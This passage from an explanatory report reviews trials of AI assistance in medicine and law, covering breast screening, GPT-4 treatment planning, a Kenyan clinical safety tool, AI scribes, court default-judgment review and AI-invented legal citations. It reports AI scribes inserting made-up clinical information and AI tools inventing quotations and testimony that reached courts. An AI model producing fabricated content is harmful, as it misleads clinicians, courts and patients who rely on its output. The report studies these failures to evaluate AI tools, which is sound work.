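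Slowing people down doesn't always make them rely less on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such designs made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue", in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Explanations aren't a dependable alternative. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task, which fits the checking model in the previous section.

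People often like the most effective designs least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people tend to find forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated these designs as more complex, and the people who trusted and liked their system most tended to do worst when its suggestions were wrong. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had found a similar mismatch a year earlier in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). People noticed more of an AI's errors when its explanations used examples, but they preferred and trusted it more when its explanations used general rules. Evaluators who choose between designs in a pilot by timing staff and asking which one they like could easily pick the one that lets through more errors.

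*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* suggests slowing people down only when a case is difficult and the AI may be wrong. But someone has to identify those cases in advance, and a difficult case may look routine if the AI's summary leaves out a crucial fact.

### How to measure deliberation

Because working time is a poor measure of deliberation, evaluators have tried other ways to observe deliberation. Everett and colleagues had two doctors grade each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing how it was produced. The scale gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or contradicted them, sensible next steps, and the final diagnosis. The graders agreed closely, but they could only grade what was written. A doctor who copied the AI's reasoning would score as well as one who had worked it out, and the AI got high marks on its own.

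Written reasons can also look equally good whether or not the decision is right. Sekwenz and colleagues had two trained people rate participants' explanations of why a post was illegal. The ratings were about the same for both kinds of advice and for people without AI. But when the AI was wrong, the two AI groups differed by 28 points in how often they chose the right provision. An evaluator who measured only the quality of the reasons would have missed this difference, which was the main finding.

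Software can record which documents someone opened before deciding. This worked well in Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, because a reviewer had to look up a line of the accounts to see it. But a caseworker can open a transcript without reading it. The log is better evidence of what someone didn't read, since a caseworker who never opened the transcript can't have checked the summary against it. Opening fewer documents may still be a good sign, though, if a search tool led the caseworker straight to the right one.

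The number of alternatives someone considered is harder to interpret now that AI can supply them. The AI in the diagnosis trial listed five possible diagnoses, while the doctors had to give only three, so a doctor could fill in the form without thinking of any. An evaluator could ask for the list before showing the AI's answer, but that is itself a forcing design and would change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that asking people to think aloud may also change their behaviour, by prompting them to put in more effort than they otherwise would.

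The most direct test is how often people follow advice that is known to be wrong. It requires seeded errors or cases with a known answer, as well as a baseline, because people sometimes make the same mistake without advice. It can also favour people who distrust everything the AI produces, since they reject bad advice along with good.

*Beyond AI advice* offers a formula that takes both kinds of mistake into account. Let p be the person's accuracy without advice and r the AI's accuracy. Let H be the share of right advice the person follows after initially getting the case wrong, and F the share of wrong advice the person follows after initially getting it right. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently,

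accuracy with advice = p × r + p × (1 − r) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × r × H.

A person advised by an AI decides correctly when both are right, when the person rejects bad advice, and when the person accepts good advice. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If, when they disagree with the AI, they follow 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, they decide correctly 83.6% of the time. Now suppose a new design makes people more sceptical, so that they follow only 20% of the wrong advice but also only 60% of the right advice. Accuracy falls to 81.6%. An evaluator who reported only that the design halved people's agreement with wrong advice would miss that it also led to more wrong decisions.

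## What happened to accuracy when clinicians used AI support?

Some of the best evidence on speed and accuracy together comes from medicine, where researchers have tested AI support on thousands of real patients. AI cut the work of reading breast scans by nearly half, with no sign that radiologists missed more cancers. Doctors planning treatment took longer with AI but made better plans. AI scribes save a little time on notes, but few researchers have checked what the notes contain.

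### Less reading in breast screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray), which two radiologists normally read. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a system trained on mammograms estimated the risk that each one showed cancer. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

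In 2023 the researchers reported that AI had cut the reading workload by 44%. They measured workload in readings, so about 88% of mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) gives the accuracy results they had by then, from the first 80,033 women. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could just barely explain. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

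When the researchers published the workload figure, they didn't yet know how many cancers the radiologists had missed. A missed tumour usually shows up as an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The researchers had chosen the rate of interval cancers in advance as the trial's main outcome, but they had to wait two years after the last screening to count them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result more than two years later, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

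| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### How a non-inferiority margin works

No trial can prove that two ways of working are equally accurate, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers can instead decide in advance how much worse the new way's results can be and still count as "no worse". This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.20 times the standard one.

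The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data therefore fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The top of that range is below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed. Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would have required the whole range to be below 1.00.

The press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless announced that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported 12% fewer interval cancers. That figure is accurate for the trial, but the difference is only 11 cancers. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. A European expert panel, in *European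 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

AI also passed only narrowly. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the ratio would have been exactly 1, but the confidence interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, and AI would have failed. So even with over 100,000 women, the trial was too small for a tool exactly as good as standard reading to pass reliably. The Home Office used far fewer cases, a few hundred asylum cases at most, to conclude that its summary tool did not affect quality.

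Choosing the margin means judging how much harm the saved work is worth. A 20% increase in interval cancers would mean one more for roughly every 2,800 women screened. AI saves about 0.88 readings per woman, so the researchers were in effect prepared to accept one more interval cancer for every 2,500 readings saved. This is the break-even calculation with readings in place of minutes.

The margin is also more lenient than it looks. Many interval cancers grow after the screening, and by the estimates ecancer quotes, radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram. That is 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group. A 20% increase in interval cancers, the limit of what the trial counted as no worse, would have added about 19 more. If radiologists had overlooked all of those, the number of overlooked cancers would have risen by two-thirds to 100%.

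The sensitivity figures make such a large rise unlikely, since radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening. Those cancers account for most of the improvement in sensitivity, which would still have been 78.4% with AI if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. But some of the additional cancers might never have made the women ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The European panel doesn't think this is the main explanation for the additional cancers, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

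MASAI is still strong evidence for using this AI system in a programme like Sweden's. It covers one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so it is weaker evidence for hospitals with different equipment or junior staff. Many Swedish regions started using AI in screening before the final results came out. As far as anyone can tell, they were right, but they could not have known that from the workload figure alone.

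### Better treatment plans that took longer

Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested AI support for decisions about patient care. These decisions often have no single right answer. A doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a lung might order a biopsy at once for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat the scan for a patient who doesn't have long to live. The researchers gave 92 American doctors an hour to work through five written cases based on real patients, revealing the information in stages. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference material.

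*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier trial that tested GPT-4 on diagnosis in much the same way.

| | Treatment decisions (means) | Diagnosis (medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 92 | 50 |
| Score with GPT-4 | 43.0% | 76% |
| Score without | 35.7% | 74% |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
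| Time per case with GPT-4 | 802 seconds | 519 seconds |
| Time per case without | 690 seconds | 565 seconds |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) |

The treatment trial provides good evidence that doctors made better decisions with GPT-4, although they took about 16% longer. In the diagnosis trial, the typical case took 8% less time with GPT-4, but the differences in time and performance could both easily be due to chance. A hospital that judged GPT-4 by time saved would therefore have rejected it for treatment decisions and might have adopted it for diagnosis.

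In the treatment trial, the extra two minutes doctors spent on each case would explain only about one point of their 6.5-point advantage, since each additional minute was associated with a score about 0.6 points higher. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points.

Length matters because graders gave points for good ideas and took none off for bad ones, so listing more options could raise a doctor's score but not lower it. In a separate assessment of harm, though, the graders rated 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of answers without it as potentially causing severe harm. The higher scores probably reflect more thorough plans, and there is little sign that those plans were more dangerous.

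It is less clear why GPT-4 didn't help more with diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, so the doctors who had access to it left much of its good advice unused. In the treatment trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the tasks, the information in the cases, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could explain the difference between the two trials. The last explanation fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the software showed every doctor GPT-4's analysis, and diagnostic scores rose.

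GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are much better at both tasks. But more recent trials also suggest that the benefit depends on who gets the advice and how. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, 85% of the students with AI made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Students have more to gain than practising doctors because they more often start from a wrong answer.

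*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also from 2026, compared formats of advice for doctors diagnosing from medical images. Doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice (−1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither format on its own made a clear difference.

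### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on real visits rather than written cases, which leave out what happens to the patient. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the record as the clinical officer types, but the clinical officer still makes every decision. A green tick means the AI has found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert requires the clinical officer to read a warning before continuing.

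Penda didn't introduce the tool to save time. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it, and visits with AI tended to be very slightly longer, so a time-saved metric would show no benefit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without AI support. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error.

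The improvement took time and coaching. At first, clinical officers who saw the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as colleagues for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. Penda then coached the officers who saw the alerts and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance, so an evaluator who stopped then might have rejected the tool.

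In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of whether patients benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other. The two groups' patients were distributed quite differently across clinics. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data fit anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

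An 8% increase would fall within MASAI's margin of 20%. But Agweyu and colleagues hadn't set a margin in advance, and they warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, but the results don't rule out a near doubling of the odds with AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

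Experts also rated 2,000 records from the trial. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. These ratings are a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters, assuming that the two move together. In this trial, ratings were clearly better in the AI group, but patients' recovery did not measurably change.

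One possible reason is that AI Consult works from the written record and prompts the clinical officer to fill in gaps, so it may improve the record more than the care. Another is that nearly all the patients recovered anyway, which left little room for improvement. The 14-day limit may also have hidden some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the infant home, there might have been no visible problems within two weeks.

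In these clinics, underuse of sound AI advice was a bigger problem than too much trust in AI. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officers' response wasn't justified.

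### AI scribes and the notes they write

Unlike AI Consult, AI scribes are meant to save time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, doctors with Nabla had reduced their time per note, measured from software logs, by 9.5% more than doctors without a scribe. With DAX, the difference was 1.7% and could easily have been due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which limited how much time the scribes could save.

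UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a reduction of 41 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster over the same two months. With only a before-and-after comparison, all 41 seconds would have been attributed to the scribe, when something else probably accounts for nearly half of them.

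This trial provides much less evidence on accuracy. In a survey, doctors who used either scribe said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". These were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. There was also one mild safety incident. Nobody counted the errors in finished notes from all three groups, so we can't calculate the excess escaped errors.

Suppose the scribe saves 23 seconds per note (41 minus 18). If it also leaves one more serious error in every thousand finished notes, it breaks even when each extra error is as bad as losing a little over six hours. If it leaves one more in every hundred, the break-even point is 38 minutes. Doctors with either scribe also scored somewhat better on measures of burnout, which this comparison doesn't include.

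UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

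NEJM Clinician adds that the recordings were deliberately difficult. Speakers had accents in two, both people wore masks in one, and one had background noise. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain. Clinicians' notes for that case averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. This was the noisy recording, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a trade report on the study.

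The raters scored the AI's drafts unedited. In practice a doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft, so the scores don't measure the quality of the notes in patients' records. They do indicate how much correcting the doctor has to do. The human notes may also have been better than usual, because the clinicians were working from a recording for a study rather than finishing a note between patients.

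AI notes can score higher overall when the baseline is ordinary notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by AI. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 on average and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83. With so few notes, that difference may be due to chance, but the total score would not reveal it even if it were real.

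Results also differ by patient age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of AI with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were about as good as the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children, and doctors spent more time on notes when they used AI.

### How many errors get through

In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for mistakes. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that 94.7% of the checked drafts had no significant errors. The other 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if left uncorrected. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor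 hadn't proposed, and a third left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

Less serious mistakes were common. Doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts and made-up information that nobody had mentioned during the visit in 11.5%. They were marking drafts about their own patients, usually on the same day, so they knew what had been said. But they could have missed the same mistakes they would miss when signing a note. The pilot also had no baseline, because nobody checked how many serious errors these doctors make when they write notes unaided.

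If the same 5.3% applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. We don't know how many of these the doctors corrected. Doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited among the 960 for which the software company supplied figures. If that rate held for all the drafts, and potentially serious errors were as common in unedited drafts as in the rest, about 60 drafts with such errors would have gone into patients' records unchanged during the two months. The number may well be lower, because doctors have more reason to leave a good draft alone. It could also be higher, because a doctor can fix a typing mistake and miss the false diabetes diagnosis.

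One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words, and another changed 69.3%. The doctor who changed the least probably saved the most time, but may have let through more errors. That doctor may also have had easier visits or cared less about style.

An error in a note can matter long after the visit. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, points out that other clinicians rely on notes when they take over a patient's care. If the scribe leaves out a warning symptom or attributes a statement to the wrong person, the next doctor may consider the wrong diagnoses. An evaluation that ended when the first doctor signed the note would miss this.

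*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* notes that clinicians already copy old errors from one visit's record into the next. It argues that AI errors may be harder to spot because they stand out less from the surrounding text. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparing signed notes, and few such comparisons exist. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use. Five systematically measured time or workload, but none systematically compared AI notes with human ones or measured the effect on clinicians' reasoning.

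### Where the freed time went

An AI scribe that saves doctors time could still help patients if the doctors use that time well. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used records from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems to compare how working patterns changed over time among the 1,809 who had received an AI scribe and those who had not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient visits, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on notes and 13 minutes less on the electronic record as a whole than they otherwise would have. They also saw about half a patient more per week.

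Much of this difference comes from changes among clinicians without a scribe. Before adjustment, time spent on notes fell by about seven minutes among clinicians with a scribe and rose by about seven among those without. Weekly visits fell in both groups, but by less among those with a scribe. At four of the five health systems, the clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that the comparison couldn't account for.

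A clinician with 20 scheduled patient hours a week would save about 34 minutes a week on the electronic record. If a visit takes half an hour, half a visit uses 15 of those minutes. It is unclear whether the other 19 or so reduced work outside scheduled hours, because that work fell by only three minutes per eight patient hours, and the drop could be due to chance.

Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure how clinicians used the time they saved on writing. They suggest that some of it went into other work on the record, such as answering patients' messages, following up test results or checking notes for accuracy. For a hospital worried about errors in the AI scribe's drafts, extra checking would be a good use of that time, but it would reduce the measured saving.

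## What have legal studies found when they measured both speed and accuracy?

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, a court can rule for the company without a trial. This ruling, a default judgment, can let the company take money from the person's wages. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. In the other cases, nobody argues the person's side, so court staff have to notice if the company hasn't proved its case.

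*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff attorneys at the court it studied spend about four minutes on each request. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys and tries to collect unpaid debts. In 4% of the cases, a defect should have prevented the judgment, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and 32% contained errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct before the court granted judgment.

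The audit also suggests what better review would take without AI. The law students who carried it out spent an average of 14 minutes per case, ten more than the court spends now. The court reviews up to 30,000 such requests a year, so the extra time would total about 5,000 hours, the working time of roughly three full-time staff. One reviewer would still be less reliable than the audit, in which three students reviewed every case and the majority decided. But a court considering an AI tool should compare it with hiring three people as well as with the present four-minute review.

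### Faster and more accurate with AI

Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model first picks out relevant passages from the case file. Software then searches for each passage in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the quoted passages.

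To test the tool, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases. They randomly chose which students got the AI's recommendations. Both groups used the same online checklist and had at most ten minutes per case.

Students with AI judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for students without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also needed 25.9% less time per requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Since the tool improved both accuracy and speed, there is no need to work out how serious errors would have to be to outweigh the time saved.

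However, the time saving may not carry over to the court. The website listed seven requirements, so a whole case took about 5.8 minutes without AI and 4.3 minutes with it. The court's attorneys already spend about four minutes per case. If that doesn't change, the tool could make their decisions more accurate without saving time.

### Which mistakes the AI prevented

We can work out how many mistakes the students made from the accuracy figures that Worledge and colleagues published for each requirement. Each group's results cover 204 case reviews.

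| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Defects missed, no AI | Defects missed, with AI | Wrong rejections, no AI | Wrong rejections, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address is proven | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Amount of the debt is proven | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
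| Ownership of the debt is proven | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration is included | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Students with AI made 76 fewer mistakes, but most of that reduction was in wrong rejections, in which a student objected to a filing that met the requirement. They made 68 fewer wrong rejections and missed only eight fewer defects. A wrong rejection makes a debt buyer spend time and money, while a missed defect can leave someone paying a debt that the buyer never proved.

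The Los Angeles court tends to make the opposite mistake from the students. In a random sample of 92 requests, it hadn't rejected any on these grounds, although six contained defects that should have prevented a judgment. Most of the measured gain in accuracy therefore comes from not rejecting valid requests, a mistake the court seldom makes.

The evidence that AI helps people catch defects is weaker. For the debtor's address, recall (the share of defective filings that reviewers catch) fell from 0.68 to 0.63 with AI, even though accuracy on that requirement rose from 85% to 92%. The fall amounts to a single review, so it may mean nothing. Most of the overall improvement in recall comes from one requirement, whether the request matches the complaint, where students with AI caught 17 of 18 defects and students without AI caught 11. For the most serious defects, those that should prevent a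 judgment, students with AI caught nine of 11 and students without it caught eight.

The unaided students' eight out of 11 is far better than the court's none out of six. The numbers are small and come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that the training, the checklist and the extra time may do more to stop unjust judgments than the AI does. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have made the unaided students more accurate than court staff.

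The ten-minute limit complicates the comparison too. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A slow student could miss a defect, or get credit for accepting a valid filing, without having checked the requirement. The limit also cut short the longest reviews, which may have made the time saving look smaller.

The AI was right about 93% of the time on its own. Students using it scored about one percentage point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong advice on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. They must also have overruled the AI dozens of times when it was right, because otherwise they would have made fewer mistakes in total.

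These results come from one four-hour session with people new to the work. Court staff who used the tool every day might learn where it goes wrong, or they might stop checking it. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court that could show whether either happens.

### Why a quotation is quick to check

If the AI states that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022 and links to the sentence with that date, a reviewer can confirm it in seconds. Without the link, the reviewer might have to look through 55 pages.

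The time savings fit this explanation. Students saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on the four requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved 7% on the debtor's agreement to the debt, where they already knew which page to look at, and 18% on ownership of the debt, where they had to reason about what they found. Both of these smaller savings could be due to chance.

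A quotation lets the reviewer check what a document contains, but not whether another page contradicts it. If the AI reports that a document is missing, it has nothing to link to, so the reviewer has to search the file anyway.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI reading aids in an experiment with 206 law students. The students had to find particular passages in a legal complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and judge how good the complaint was. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw a copy with passages highlighted by AI, some had both and some had neither.

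Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary gave them more to read. A highlight points the reader to the original text, but a reader checking a summary still has to find the passage it came from. These summaries were very short, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer summaries that asylum caseworkers use.

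The kind of highlighting also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not make them faster. The first kind also made them trust the summaries more, which is an advantage only if the summaries are accurate.

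### Drafting memos, letters and contracts

*Lawyering in the Age of AI* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early trial of AI for legal writing. The 59 law students who took part worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

Newer tools did better a year later. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments a junior lawyer might get, such as a memo for a partner, a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on documents retrieved from a database. Graders marked the work without knowing how the students had produced it. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results.

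| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six | | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Invented facts or sources, in all assignments | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The trial is good evidence that AI can make legal writing faster and better, mostly by making it clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. With o1-preview, accuracy improved only when students analysed a single document they had been given. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that accuracy got worse on one assignment with Vincent AI. A higher total score can therefore hide a loss of accuracy, as it can with the AI scribes' notes.

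Students working without AI also invented material. If every student finished, each condition covers 254 assignments, so there were about 1.6 inventions per hundred assignments without AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. That difference could be due to chance, and it is out of date as a measure of current models because o1-preview came out in 2024.

Schwarcz and colleagues also report that o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140%. The 140% figure is hard to interpret because the largest time saving with that model was 28%, which makes a person only 39% faster. The rest must come from the quality scores or from how the researchers combined them with the times. A law firm that wants to know whether its clients will get sound advice needs separate results for speed and quality.

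Students' impressions were again unreliable. Vincent AI saved them more time and o1-preview improved the quality of their work more, but they thought the reverse.

In a 2026 trial, Schwarcz and three colleagues looked at what happens when AI is no longer available. About 100 law students summarised the law from a packet of materials, answered questions about it, applied it to a client's problem and then revised their analysis. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, those who had AI for the first task finished sooner and did 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the next two tasks, which everyone did without AI, so for these students saving time at the start did not mean understanding less later.

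In the last task, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos tended to improve, and some strong ones got worse. The law school's article suggests that AI was replacing careful thought. But marks depend partly on luck, so a memo with an unusually high mark will tend to get a lower one the next time, even if it hasn't changed. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* adds that Schwarcz thinks tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. The study can't separate these explanations because no students revised without AI.

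### Invented citations in real cases

Some lawyers have filed AI-invented material in court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. Lawyers account for 587, including 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

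In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Writing for the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) concludes that the lawyer used AI to write much or all of the brief, took no steps to verify it, and then gave misleading answers about what she had done.

Elrod observes that AI now often invents quotations from real cases instead of inventing the cases. The invented quotations are harder to spot because looking up the case name is no longer enough. But software could find most of them by searching the text of each decision for the quoted words, much as the Default Assistant does with its own quotations. A firm could add that check and lose almost no time.

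Summaries can go wrong in the same way. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 because his brief in a murder appeal included testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that he had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

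We can't work out from any of this how often AI-assisted legal work is wrong, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers filed. If American lawyers filed 100,000 of them in the period that produced the 361 cases, about one in 280 led to an entry on the list, but the rate would be about one in 28,000 if they filed ten million.

The number of errors is unknown as well. Charlotin lists decisions, and one decision may cover a single false citation or twenty. The list leaves out fabrications that no judge or opponent noticed, and fake citations that had nothing to do with AI. The steep rise since 2024 could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that judges have learned what to look for. Social Science Space points out that the listed cases are very few compared with all the lawsuits in American courts, but that courts may be missing other cases.

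Researchers can measure a hallucination rate if they choose the questions themselves. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and the figure covers only their answers. The rate of errors that reach court filings also depends on how many mistakes lawyers catch first, which neither the article's figure nor Charlotin's list includes.

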